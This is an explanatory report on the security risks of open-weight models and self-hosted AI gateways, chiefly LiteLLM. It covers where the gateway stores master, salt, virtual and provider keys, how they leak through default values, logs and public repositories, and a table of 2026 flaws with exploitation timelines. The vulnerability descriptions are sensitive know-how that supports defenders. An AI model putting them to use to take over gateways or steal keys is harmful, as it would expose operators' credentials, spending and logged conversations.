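# Security risks of open-weight models and self-hosted AI gateways such as LiteLLM

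## How open-weight models, model servers and gateways fit together

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers, and its developer is the company or laboratory that trained it. To use the model, an organisation loads the parameters into an inference server, a program that receives requests and produces the model's answers. It often puts a gateway in front of the server. The gateway is software that checks who is calling, chooses a model, forwards the request and records the use. It commonly also sends requests to providers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that run models on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that other software can call. LiteLLM, an open-source project, is one of the most widely used gateways.

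The operator, the organisation that runs these components, has to patch the software, guard the keys and notice misuse, which a provider would otherwise do. This proved hard in 2026. Tech Trenches, an engineering newsletter, describes how attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and again in October. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* covers two bugs that let an ordinary user of a gateway take it over or collect its keys. The developer of an open-weight model has almost no control over it once the files are public.

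### The model and its server

Open-weight models are released with less material than open source ones. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well as their weights. By this definition, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. Nearly all the models that companies adopt are open-weight. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases for its 2026 survey of the field, and according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, none of them supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An operator can therefore run and alter such a model but cannot check what data it was trained on.

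A small inference server is easy to set up. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop with the program llama.cpp. One command downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site where developers post model files, and started a server that accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's API without requiring a key. The missing key is harmless while the server accepts requests only from the laptop itself, but much riskier if strangers can reach the server.

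Most people who download Kimi K3, one of the largest models, cannot run it. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM, a server program built for heavy use, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors to run it, and that Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more.

Both small and large model servers tend to accept requests in OpenAI's format, and gateways rely on this. An application written for a paid service can therefore use a local server with little more than a change of address.

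### One request, step by step

Suppose an application in a company's legal department needs a summary of a contract. It sends the text to the gateway along with a virtual key, which the gateway issued to that one application. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes what happens next.

1. The gateway looks for the virtual key in a fast temporary store and, if it is not there, in its database. It checks that the key is valid and under its budget. The operator can also restrict a key to certain models.
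2. It applies rate limits, in requests and tokens per minute (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). Separate limits cover the key, the user, the team and the whole server.
3. The router picks a destination. The application asked for a model by name, and that name stands for a group of one or more deployments, which might be two servers in the company's own data centre or an account with a provider. The router spreads the load among them.
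4. The gateway translates the request into the form that the destination expects, attaches the right credential and sends it. For a paid service the credential is a provider key, the operator's own secret with that company, which the application never sees. For an in-house server it is whatever that server demands, possibly nothing.
5. The answer goes back to the application. Only then does the gateway record the spending, update the rate-limit counts and pass a copy to any logging tools.

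*LiteLLM AI Proxy*, an internal planning page from Washington University, describes a smaller version of the same path. The gateway rejects requests that are over budget and sends the rest to Microsoft's cloud, Databricks or the university's own cluster.

The gateway's fallbacks and image downloads both matter for security. When a deployment fails, the router first retries within the same group, then moves to the next group on the operator's fallback list. If that list leads from an in-house model to a paid one, the contract in the request goes to an outside provider whenever the in-house server is down, and an operator who chose self-hosting for privacy may not notice. When a caller supplies an image's web address and the provider doesn't accept one, LiteLLM downloads the image itself, up to 50 megabytes, and sends the contents to the provider.

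The late bookkeeping in step 5 keeps the gateway fast because the answer doesn't wait for a database write. Presumably, a burst of simultaneous requests can also exceed a budget before the count is updated. The record may contain the conversation too. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* describes built-in connections that send a model's inputs and outputs to outside tools such as Langfuse. Operators can turn off logging of message text and remove details about the key, but only with some tools.

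### A library, a proxy, or neither knowingly

LiteLLM comes in two forms. The first is a Python library that a programmer installs in an application, which can then call any of more than 100 model services through one function. In LiteLLM's examples, the same few lines of code call OpenAI, Anthropic or a Llama 2 model on a local Ollama server (another small inference server), with little changed except the model's name and the key or address. This form has no separate gateway or virtual keys, and the application itself holds the provider keys, usually in environment variables.

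The second form is the standalone gateway, also called a proxy. Operators usually run it from a container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs. LiteLLM needs a Postgres database and a master key (the administrator's key) before it can offer virtual keys, spend tracking and the admin page. LiteLLM recommends the proxy to teams that serve a whole organisation and the library to programmers working on their own projects.

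The proxy calls the library whenever it contacts a model, so a malicious change to the package can reach users of both. A flaw in the admin functions affects only deployments that run the proxy.

Some organisations have LiteLLM without having chosen it, because installing a Python package automatically installs the packages it depends on. Li Zhao, a consultant at the security firm Black Duck, told ITPro that many organisations use gateway technology "indirectly through platforms, frameworks, and internal tooling". An inventory of only the software that staff deliberately installed would not include LiteLLM in these cases.

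Download counts give some idea of the scale, although published figures differ. LiteLLM's page, which links to the download statistics for PyPI (the public index of Python packages), gives 92.2 million for the month before 10 October 2026. ITPro reported 97 million that same month. The lower figure is better to use because readers can trace it. Neither figure counts users, because automated build systems download the package repeatedly and a single company can account for thousands of downloads a day.

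### Why organisations choose this arrangement

Most surveys rank cost first among the reasons to use open-weight models. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* (Reuters, November 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini of 500 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. AI spending had run significantly above budget or expectations at 59% of the companies, by 24% on average. Open-weight tokens were on average 87% cheaper than closed ones. Open-weight models handled 72% of September's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, but took only 27% of spending. If both shares refer to OpenRouter, they imply a price per token about 86% lower, which is consistent with the 87% figure. Nearly six in ten executives plan more open-weight use, but only 259 answered that question, according to EconoTimes'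 *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026).

Privacy is the other common motive. Mozilla found that developers rank it alongside cost as a top reason for choosing a model. A model on the operator's own machines sends no data to the company that trained it, and nobody outside can change it or take it away. Users of hosted models can lose access, as they did in June 2026 when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after an export directive from the US Commerce Department. Tech Trenches notes that GitHub's coding assistant got Fable 5 back only nineteen days later.

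A gateway puts several models behind one interface, so an operator can reroute traffic when a provider fails and see each team's spending in one place. Washington University said it looked at LiteLLM for central access and per-team cost tracking.

Estimates of how widely organisations use open-weight models depend on what is counted. The steepest growth figure comes from Databricks, a data company that sells access to models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites the company's index, in which the open-weight share of enterprise token traffic rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. This is a vendor's figure reported second-hand, and it may reflect a few heavy users. *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives a broader picture, based on SlashData's May survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open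 models, 71% used closed ones and half used both, which is the mixture that a gateway serves. Yet only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, against 63% for closed models. The developers cited deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure as obstacles, and seldom model quality. Security patching is part of that burden.

None of these figures measures self-hosting. Every request in the OpenRouter data went to a provider's machine, whatever the model's licence. A company can use open-weight models heavily without running an inference server, in which case its exposure lies in the gateway and its keys.

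### How far the open models trail

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November), and the measure excludes any stronger models that laboratories may have kept private.

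When the frontier moves fast, a short lag in time can still mean a wide gap in ability. On a different and recently revised index, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. It forecast that the lag could reach nine months if limits on chips and on learning from rivals' outputs slow the Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Most of these comparisons also use hosted versions of the open models. Mozilla's figures show the best open model that fits on one server trailing the top by 10 points, and the best that fits on a single processor trailing by 23, so an operator with modest hardware is further behind than comparisons of hosted models suggest.

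For security, hacking skill is the more telling measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own index. The tests differ, so the two results do not show that the gap is widening again. Both came before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the strongest hosted models, before similar skills become available without the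 same safeguards.

### What a developer can still do after release

Release control is any means by which a developer limits who uses a model and for what. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines has considerable release control. The comparison below follows AISI's account of what developers give up when they release weights openly.

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | After others have downloaded the weights |
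|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Every caller needs an account | Gone: anyone can copy the files and pass them on |
| Monitor use | The developer can scan requests and answers for misuse | Gone: copies run on private systems |
| Refuse requests | Trained refusals and outside filters both apply | Trained refusals travel with the weights, but users can often reverse them easily; the developer's filters stay behind |
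| Suspend a user | The developer closes the account | Gone |
| Update safeguards | One change reaches every user | A new version helps only those who adopt it |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026 | The developer can delete its own download page; other copies keep working |

Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them through an API. These developers keep all six controls over their API customers but have none over anyone who has a copy of the weights. A provider that hosts another developer's open-weight model can also choose to police its own customers.

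An operator can recreate some of the controls in the left-hand column for its own staff. Virtual keys identify callers, logs record what they asked, and cancelling a key ends that caller's access. These controls don't restrain an operator who wants to misuse the model, and they cover only the models that the operator knows it is running. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that, in a September 2026 survey of organisations with 100 or more staff, 27% of those that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

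## The keys a gateway stores and how they leak

A gateway accepts both virtual keys and a master key, but they give callers very different powers. For example, the legal department can use its virtual key to request contract summaries up to a budget, while anyone with the master key can change that budget. The gateway also stores provider keys, which a thief can use without going through the gateway.

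| Secret | Where LiteLLM keeps it | Protection there | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key | Environment variable or configuration file | None: plain text | Create keys, users and models; change settings; log in to the admin page |
| Salt key | Environment variable | None: plain text | Decrypt the provider keys in a copy of the database |
| Virtual key | Database table | A one-way hash | Call the models it allows, within its limits |
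| Provider key | Environment variable, configuration file or database | Plain text in the first two, encryption in the database | Call the provider directly, bypassing the gateway |
| Cloud credentials | The machine's cloud login, a credentials file or the database | Encryption only in the database | Anything the cloud account permits that identity to do |
| Database password | Environment variable or configuration file | Plain text, unless the operator encrypts it | Read logs, user records and settings; copy the encrypted keys |

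An operator can also keep most of these in an outside secret store, such as AWS Secrets Manager or HashiCorp Vault.

### The master key and the salt key

LiteLLM's *Quickstart* calls the master key "the root credential for the gateway". It authorises every administrative call and, by default, is also the password to the admin page. If the key is set in both the environment variable and the configuration file, the gateway uses the one in the file, according to LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*. So an operator can replace a leaked key in the environment, restart the gateway, and still be using the leaked key if the file contains it. When the key does change, everyone is signed out of the admin page, so the operator can tell that the replacement worked.

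LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database with a secret called the salt key, if the operator has set one. Otherwise it uses the master key, so anyone who has both the master key and a copy of the database can read every provider key in it.

LiteLLM hashes the salt key once with SHA-256, a one-way function, and uses the result as the encryption key for NaCl SecretBox, a well-regarded cipher that also detects tampering. The weak point is the hashing step. SHA-256 is fast and LiteLLM adds no random data to the input, so a thief with a copy of the database can test guesses very quickly. This can reveal a short or published salt key, but not a long random one. The sample settings in LiteLLM's *Production rollout* contain the salt key "sk-salt-change-me", and the startup check that LiteLLM documents covers only the master key.

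LiteLLM also has no procedure for changing the salt key in place, so an operator whose salt key leaks has to enter every stored credential again. When a separate salt key exists, replacing the master key only requires changing its value and restarting the gateway, but using the wrong procedure makes every stored credential unreadable. An operator who knows this may well hesitate to replace a master key that has only possibly leaked.

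### Virtual keys

LiteLLM shows a new virtual key once and stores only its SHA-256 hash. The gateway can check a key against the hash, but a thief who copies the hashes cannot turn them back into working keys. No other secret the gateway stores is better protected, but hashing does not protect the original key, which sits in the settings of whatever application uses it. LiteLLM can also copy virtual keys to an outside secret store, though this option is off by default.

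A virtual key's permissions depend partly on who owns it. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, an application's key can normally call only the models on its list, but an administrator's key carries the administrator's role, so it can manage keys, users and teams unless someone restricts it. The admin page limits new keys to model calls by default, so the risk comes mostly from keys that administrators create through the API or mark "Full Access". If an administrator pastes such a key into a chat tool, the tool gets nearly the same access as the master key.

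### Provider keys, cloud roles and the database password

Operators can put a provider key in an environment variable, the configuration file, or the admin page. LiteLLM encrypts keys entered on the admin page and saves them in its database. Anyone who obtains a provider key can call OpenAI or Anthropic directly, bypassing the gateway's budgets, logs and model restrictions. The only remaining limits are those the provider enforces on the account.

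Some model services accept a cloud identity, such as a role, in place of a key. A role is a set of permissions that a company such as Amazon or Google attaches to a machine, and programs on that machine pick up its credentials automatically. LiteLLM's example code for Google's Vertex AI contains no key because the library uses the machine's Google login. Other setups, including one in another LiteLLM example, point an environment variable at a credentials file. In LiteLLM's *Adding LLM Credentials*, the operator enters Google credentials on the admin page, and LiteLLM encrypts them in the database like any provider key.

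A cloud identity may permit much more than model calls. After the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, the security firm Wiz observed the attacker using stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, the attacker was checking whether stolen Amazon credentials could reach AI models. In a small number of environments, the attacker then listed the account's users, roles and access keys.

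The database password is part of the database's address, which LiteLLM reads from the environment or the configuration file. LiteLLM's *Security best practices* warns operators not to commit secrets to the configuration file, yet the production sample puts a database password there in plain text. An older sample file uses "litellm" as both username and password, but the file doesn't publish the database's port, so a stranger on the internet can't try the password.

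An intruder can learn a lot without an encryption key, because LiteLLM encrypts credentials but keeps spend logs, audit logs, and user and team records in plain text. The spend logs can contain whole requests and answers. Cached prompts and answers are also in plain text, whether they are stored in Redis, in Amazon S3 or on disk.

So the encryption helps if a thief has only the database, for instance from a stolen backup, but not if an intruder controls the gateway's machine. Penligent (2026), summarising research by Obsidian Security, reports that such an intruder can reach secrets including the master key, the salt key, the database address and the provider credentials.

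### Leaks that need no software flaw

In May 2026 a Reddit user complained that LiteLLM's example settings came with the master key "sk-1234" and that nothing checked the key at startup. The user had installed version 1.86.0 with those settings, and the gateway accepted the key. OffSeq republished the post, including its severity score of 9.8 out of 10, as *LiteLLM (48K stars) ships with master API key sk-1234*.

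LiteLLM's files support the first half of the complaint. A sample startup file sets the master key to sk-1234 and publishes the gateway on port 4000, though a comment describes the credentials as placeholders for local evaluation. Another example, for Google's key-management service, encrypts the database address but sets the master key to sk-1234 on the next line.

The second half is out of date. The gateway now refuses to start if the master key is missing, blank or a publicly known unsafe value, which LiteLLM concedes its documentation and tutorials had widely advertised. The check for a missing key matters just as much, because a gateway without a master key accepts every request. In the *Quickstart*, the operator now generates random master and salt keys during installation.

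Older installations don't benefit until someone upgrades them, and nobody seems to know how many still use the sample key. The Reddit user found "hundreds" of LiteLLM gateways on Shodan, an index of machines reachable from the internet, and guessed that many used the sample key, but did not test any. The 9.8 score is far too high except for gateways that strangers can reach and that still use the sample key.

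Other projects that bundle LiteLLM can reintroduce a default master key. Laradock, a collection of ready-made containers for developers, sets the master key of its LiteLLM container to "sk-laradock" by default. A check for the key in LiteLLM's own tutorials probably won't catch it.

**An admin page open to the internet.** LiteLLM serves the admin page and the model API from the same address and port. An operator who opens the port so that an outside application can call a model also exposes the login page, unless something in front of the gateway filters the traffic. The password is the master key unless the operator has set a separate one in the environment. A LiteLLM setting turns off login with either password, so that only users in the database or staff who use the company's single sign-on can get in.

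Some routes may not have required a login. Pass-through endpoints forward requests to an outside service largely unchanged. According to the release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.84.0*, these endpoints accepted callers without a key before that version unless authentication was explicitly turned on. Operators of the free edition could not turn it on, because LiteLLM had reserved the setting for paying customers. If such an endpoint also supplied a provider key, strangers could run up charges on that key.

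Keys can also leak in transit. LiteLLM encrypts its connections to providers by default, but it encrypts connections from callers only if the operator supplies a certificate. Unless the operator does so, or other software in front of the gateway encrypts those connections, callers send their virtual keys across the network in readable form, as do administrators whenever they use the master key.

**Configuration in a public repository.** Developers keep configuration files next to their code and sometimes publish both. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that Wiz checked 50 leading AI companies and found leaked secrets it could verify at 65% of them. Many were in places a quick check would miss, such as deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal projects. One company with 14 listed members and no public repositories had still leaked a secret.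 In another case, a token in a deleted copy gave access to about a thousand private models.

The rate may not hold for gateway operators in general, but their configuration files can end up in the same places. Deleting the file afterwards leaves the key valid until someone revokes it. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the LiteLLM project itself published a master key in May 2026 and failed to revoke it, which led to the malicious release in October.

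Spending caps and expiry dates on virtual keys are optional. Operators can set defaults and ceilings for all new keys, but they don't have to, and a key with neither a cap nor an expiry date keeps working for anyone who has it until someone notices. LiteLLM also lets operators write their own check on key creation, for example to require that every key expire, but that check does not run on edits. A user can create a key that complies and then remove its expiry date, unless the operator adds a second check or uses a newer one that covers every change.

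A common small setup runs LiteLLM without a database. It has no virtual keys or spend tracking, so every application has to use the master key, which is an administrator's key, and budgets are not enforced. LiteLLM gives the example of a gateway with a $100 limit that shows a single warning at startup, then keeps serving requests past $100 with no error or alert.

### Leaks through logs

Keys can leak through logs even when an operator stores them correctly. LiteLLM disclosed such a case on 18 March 2026. Operators can add custom guardrails, which are filters that inspect a request and return a verdict, and LiteLLM logs what they return. Some guardrails returned the entire request instead of a verdict. While LiteLLM processes a request, it keeps the caller's original headers attached, including the authorisation header, which contains the caller's key. The logging code did not remove these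 headers, so LiteLLM wrote the key to the log in plain text.

According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), the keys could then appear in the spend logs on the admin page, where administrators could see them. They could also appear in traces, detailed records of each request that many companies send to a separate monitoring system, where anyone with access to that system could see them. The flaw did not let anyone bypass the gateway's checks, and it affected only operators whose guardrails returned the full request. LiteLLM rated it high severity and fixed it in version 1.82.3. LiteLLM listed the incident's duration as unknown, so affected operators have to search whatever logs they still have and replace any key they find.

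There were similar leaks before. Intruder's entry for an old flaw describes masking code that hid only the first five characters of a key and logged the rest. Before version 1.80.11, failed health checks could expose unmasked authorisation headers, according to Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting litellm package* (2026). Since a health check is a call from the gateway to a model, the headers presumably contained provider keys.

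Outside tools have the same problem. Braintrust, which sells software for recording and evaluating model calls, found that its LiteLLM integration could save provider credentials that applications passed with a request. In *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials*, Braintrust offers a search for affected records but warns that an empty result doesn't prove safety, because an application can pass a credential under any name. The fixed version records only settings Braintrust knows to be harmless. This is safer than removing known secrets, which fails when a secret turns up in an unexpected place.

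A model's responses can also contain secrets. In October 2026 LiteLLM reported cases where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put a user's GitHub token into the body of a response. A coding agent runs commands that the model writes, so a token could plausibly end up in one of them. If the gateway logs response bodies, it logs the token. Masking the authorisation header would not help, because the token is in the conversation and is not one of the gateway's own keys.

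LiteLLM first thought that attackers had obtained the tokens for October's malicious release this way. According to The Vanguard USA, the final analysis found that the first token came from a different system, which the attackers had entered with the unrevoked master key. That leaves no known theft by this route. The finding doesn't affect the observation about Claude Code, though Help Net Security doesn't report how often it happens. Operators who log coding agents' traffic in full should assume that their logs contain some credentials.

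### Why a self-hosted model depends more on the gateway

For a request to a paid provider, the gateway checks the virtual key, and then the provider checks its own key, counts the spending and watches for abuse. A self-hosted model may have only the gateway's check. The llama.cpp server that Lasn ran on a laptop required no key, and LiteLLM's examples connect to local Ollama and Hugging Face models using only an address.

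In that arrangement, anyone who gets past the gateway can use the model. So can anyone who reaches the inference server's address directly, and their requests wouldn't appear in the gateway's logs. If the company trained the model on its own documents, a stranger can ask the model about their contents.

Dollar budgets also work poorly for self-hosted models. LiteLLM calculates spending from a list of prices per model, and a model on the operator's own machines has no bill, so a $50 budget presumably never runs out unless the operator assigns the model a price. Limits on requests and tokens per minute still work, and they match the harm better, because a thief uses up processor time that staff are waiting for.

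### What each leak costs: an example

Suppose a company has issued 40 virtual keys, none of them to an administrator, each with a cap of $50 a day. It has accounts with three providers, each of which enforces a cap of $20,000 a month, and it runs one self-hosted model behind the gateway. This example uses invented numbers and a 30-day month.

| What leaks | Most a thief can spend in a day | Most in 30 days | What else is lost |
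|---|---|---|---|
| One virtual key | $50 | $1,500 | Use of the models on that key's list |
| All 40 virtual keys | $2,000 | $60,000 | Use of every model on any key's list |
| Master key | $60,000 | $60,000 | Logged conversations, control of settings, free use of the self-hosted model |
| Database, without the encryption key | $0 | $0 | Logged conversations, user and team records |
| Database and the encryption key | $60,000 | $60,000 | The same, plus provider keys that work outside the gateway |

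Over a full month, 40 leaked virtual keys can cost as much as the master key, because 40 × $50 × 30 is $60,000, the same as three accounts at $20,000 each. But if the company notices after three days, one virtual key has cost at most $150 and all 40 at most $6,000. A thief with the master key can create uncapped keys and may reach all three provider limits on the first day, if the providers answer fast enough.

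The thief's usage counts toward the same provider limits as the company's. If staff normally use $25,000 a month, the thief can use at most another $35,000, but everyone loses access once the limits are reached. A provider that detects abuse may also restrict the whole account, which would affect all 40 applications even if only one key had leaked. LiteLLM can label each request with the hash of its virtual key so that the provider can tell which key is being abused, but this option is off by default.

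Virtual keys, including any that the thief created, keep working after a company replaces a stolen master key. The company also has to cancel the keys it doesn't recognise and check that the thief hasn't raised the limits on the others.

The harm from a stolen database depends on the encryption key. If the company set a strong, secret salt key, a thief can't get working keys from a stolen copy, though the conversations in it may be worth more than $60,000 to a competitor. If the company never set a salt key and its master key was sk-1234, anyone with the copy can decrypt the keys, and the theft belongs in the last row of the table. This is one reason code flaws that expose the database, such as the one LiteLLM patched in April 2026, are so serious. A thief who can also write to the database could presumably raise budgets or add a key.

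The loss in the last row is also the hardest to contain. Switching off the gateway stops misuse of the virtual keys and the master key, but a copied provider key keeps working until the company revokes it at the provider. If nobody does, the $60,000 becomes available again when the limits reset the next month.

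## Flaws in gateway code and how quickly they are exploited

Flaws in the gateway's code can expose its keys even when the operator has stored them correctly. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* lists 14 flaws in the code for 2026, excluding a duplicate and an entry on malicious releases. That is as many as it lists for 2024 and 2025 combined. The rise may partly reflect closer inspection, since LiteLLM hired auditors and began paying for bug reports after the malicious release in March.

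Four of the 14 flaws need no account, though two of these work only in certain configurations. Seven need only a virtual key or an account without gateway-wide administrator rights, so a leaked key or ordinary account can be far more dangerous than one would expect from its spending cap. The other three need administrator rights or something close to them.

The table covers the most important flaws of the year, including two that GitLab's list omits.

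| Flaw | Cause | Access an attacker needs | Effect | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The gateway put the caller's key into the text of a database query | Network access only | Read the database, possibly change it | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | The preview of a tool server ran any command the caller supplied | Any valid key | Run commands on the gateway's machine | 1.83.7 |
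| CVE-2026-59822 | A failed login to the tool endpoint became a blank identity | Network access only | Use the connected tools | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-49468 (Starlette's part is CVE-2026-48710) | The login check and the router read different addresses | Network access, in some deployments | Reach administrative functions | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | The settings function did not check the caller's role | Any valid key | Change settings, read files, run code | 1.83.0 |
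| CVE-2026-59823 | Callers could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests | Any account | Collect provider keys | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Callers could again redirect outgoing requests | Any account | Collect provider credentials | 1.88.6 or 1.96.2, depending on the release line |
| CVE-2026-47101 | Users could give a new key permissions they lacked themselves | An ordinary account | Reach administrative functions | 1.83.14 |
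| CVE-2026-47102 | Users could edit their own role | An organisation administrator's account, or an ordinary one combined with CVE-2026-47101 | Become administrator of the whole gateway | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Custom guardrail code could escape its restrictions | An administrator's account, or an ordinary one before 1.82.0 | Run code on the gateway's machine | 1.83.10 |

### The database flaw and the 36 hours

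LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a SQL injection flaw, a type of bug programmers have known how to prevent for decades. One of the database queries that check a caller's key included the submitted text directly instead of passing it as a separate value, so a caller could submit text that the database treated as part of the command. The query ran before the gateway had authenticated the caller, so anyone who could reach the gateway could exploit the flaw.

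Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say in *Security Update* that LiteLLM received the report through its bug bounty programme and released the fix before publishing the advisory. *Race Against The Patch*, the security firm STAR Labs' account of its own attacks on LiteLLM, dates the fixed version to 19 April 2026.

*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) gives the rest of the timeline. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, the security firm that captured the attack traffic. LiteLLM posted the advisory in its own repository at 21:14 UTC on 20 April. GitHub added it to its global database, which feeds automatic alerts, at 16:17 on 24 April. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came 36 hours and 7 minutes later, at 04:24 on 26 April. Operators who relied on alerts had a day and a half to upgrade, while those who followed LiteLLM's own releases had about a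 week.

The attacker targeted three tables, which held virtual keys, stored provider credentials and the gateway's settings, and skipped less valuable ones, such as those for users and teams. When one table name failed, the attacker retried with the exact form that LiteLLM uses. Clark infers from this that the attacker had read the published database layout or had help from an AI model. The same tool was then used from a second internet address to try two key-management functions without a key.

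Sysdig saw no calls made with extracted keys, no new virtual keys and no reuse of provider credentials. Clark concludes that the attacker either failed to get a usable key or chose not to use one.

Clark describes the contents of the tables as ready to use, which probably overstates the danger to a well-configured gateway, because LiteLLM uses hashing and encryption. But Clark also says the settings table typically contains the master key. If a thief could read it there, a single theft would unlock the provider keys of a gateway that has no separate salt key.

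Dholakia and Jaffer advised operators whose gateways were reachable from untrusted networks to search their database's query history for signs of the attack. Clark advised operators of internet-facing gateways to replace every key, even if they had not confirmed a theft. Clark's advice is safer, because a query history helps only if the database kept one for the whole period.

On 8 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (MITRE, 2026). CISA lists flaws only when it has evidence that attackers are using them, and federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline. The listing came 12 days after the attempt that Sysdig saw, too late to serve as a first warning.

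### Tool servers and a login check that read the wrong address

CISA's next LiteLLM entry involved tool servers, programs that give a model access to outside resources such as databases or code repositories. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic created. Some run elsewhere, while others start as programs on the gateway's own machine.

When a user previewed a tool server before saving it, LiteLLM started whatever program the user's settings named. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this let any user with a valid login run commands on the host in versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, scores 8.7 out of 10 for severity. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to fix it, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*.

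The problem was wider than LiteLLM. On 15 April the security firm OX Security had warned that Anthropic's MCP software kit runs any command it is given. LiteLLM responded by restricting the preview to administrators, who can still run commands.

A third entry, CVE-2026-59822, can be exploited without a key. LiteLLM can pass a caller's login to a tool server that does its own checking. When the gateway could not validate a key, it could fall back on this pass-through and continue with a blank identity, so a stranger with made-up credentials could reach the tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 1.84.0 as the fixed version. CISA added this flaw on 2 September, according to Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), eight weeks after INCIBE's publication date.

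The remaining login bypass came from Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM is built on. Starlette reconstructed the address of each request using its Host header, which names the site the caller wants. LiteLLM's login check relied on this reconstructed address, but the software used the real path to choose which function to run. By sending a misleading header, a caller could make the gateway check permission for one function and then run another.

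Most deployments are not vulnerable, according to *LiteLLM* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. The attack is blocked by any front-end service that checks the Host header, such as Cloudflare or a reverse proxy (a server that receives requests on the gateway's behalf) that accepts only a fixed list of hostnames. LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixed the flaw, and versions 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2 added further protection.

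This flaw has two CVE numbers, which can mislead anyone checking for it. CVE-2026-48710 refers to Starlette's part, and OSV lists LiteLLM's advisory as CVE-2026-49468. LiteLLM's notice links to Starlette's number, so an operator should search for both.

The Host-header flaw is most dangerous when combined with CVE-2026-42271. Running commands through the preview normally requires a valid key, but the Host-header flaw can bypass that login check, so a stranger could take over an exposed gateway that has both flaws.

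### Missing role checks and redirected requests

Some of the year's worst flaws came from functions that checked whether callers had logged in but not what they were allowed to do. One of these, CVE-2026-35029, was in the function that changes the gateway's settings. According to OSV, any logged-in user could use it to read files on the server, load their own code, or replace the administrator's username and password. Operators could not prevent this by changing settings, so they had to upgrade or limit who held a key.

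In an earlier notice, also titled *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer credit the firm Lakera with finding this flaw and say that version 1.83.0 fixed it. The same release fixed a flaw in LiteLLM's password handling. Several functions returned users' password hashes to anyone logged in, and one login function accepted the hash in place of the password, so a logged-in user could take another user's hash and log in as them.

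In October, Check Point, a security company, published an article on CVE-2026-35029 and a second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, which let users redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so collect its provider keys. Infosecurity Magazine reports that both flaws affect versions before 1.83.9. LiteLLM's own advisory gives a different version for the role check and is the better source for that flaw, but 1.83.9 is a reasonable minimum for anyone who wants both fixes. Check Point's article was still urging users to upgrade months after the repair.

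In request redirection, a caller changes a model's address but not the provider key, so the gateway sends its own key to whoever runs the new address. LiteLLM fixed a flaw of this kind in 2024, but its check looked for the address only at the top level of a request. The function that tests model connections accepted the address one level down, where the check missed it.

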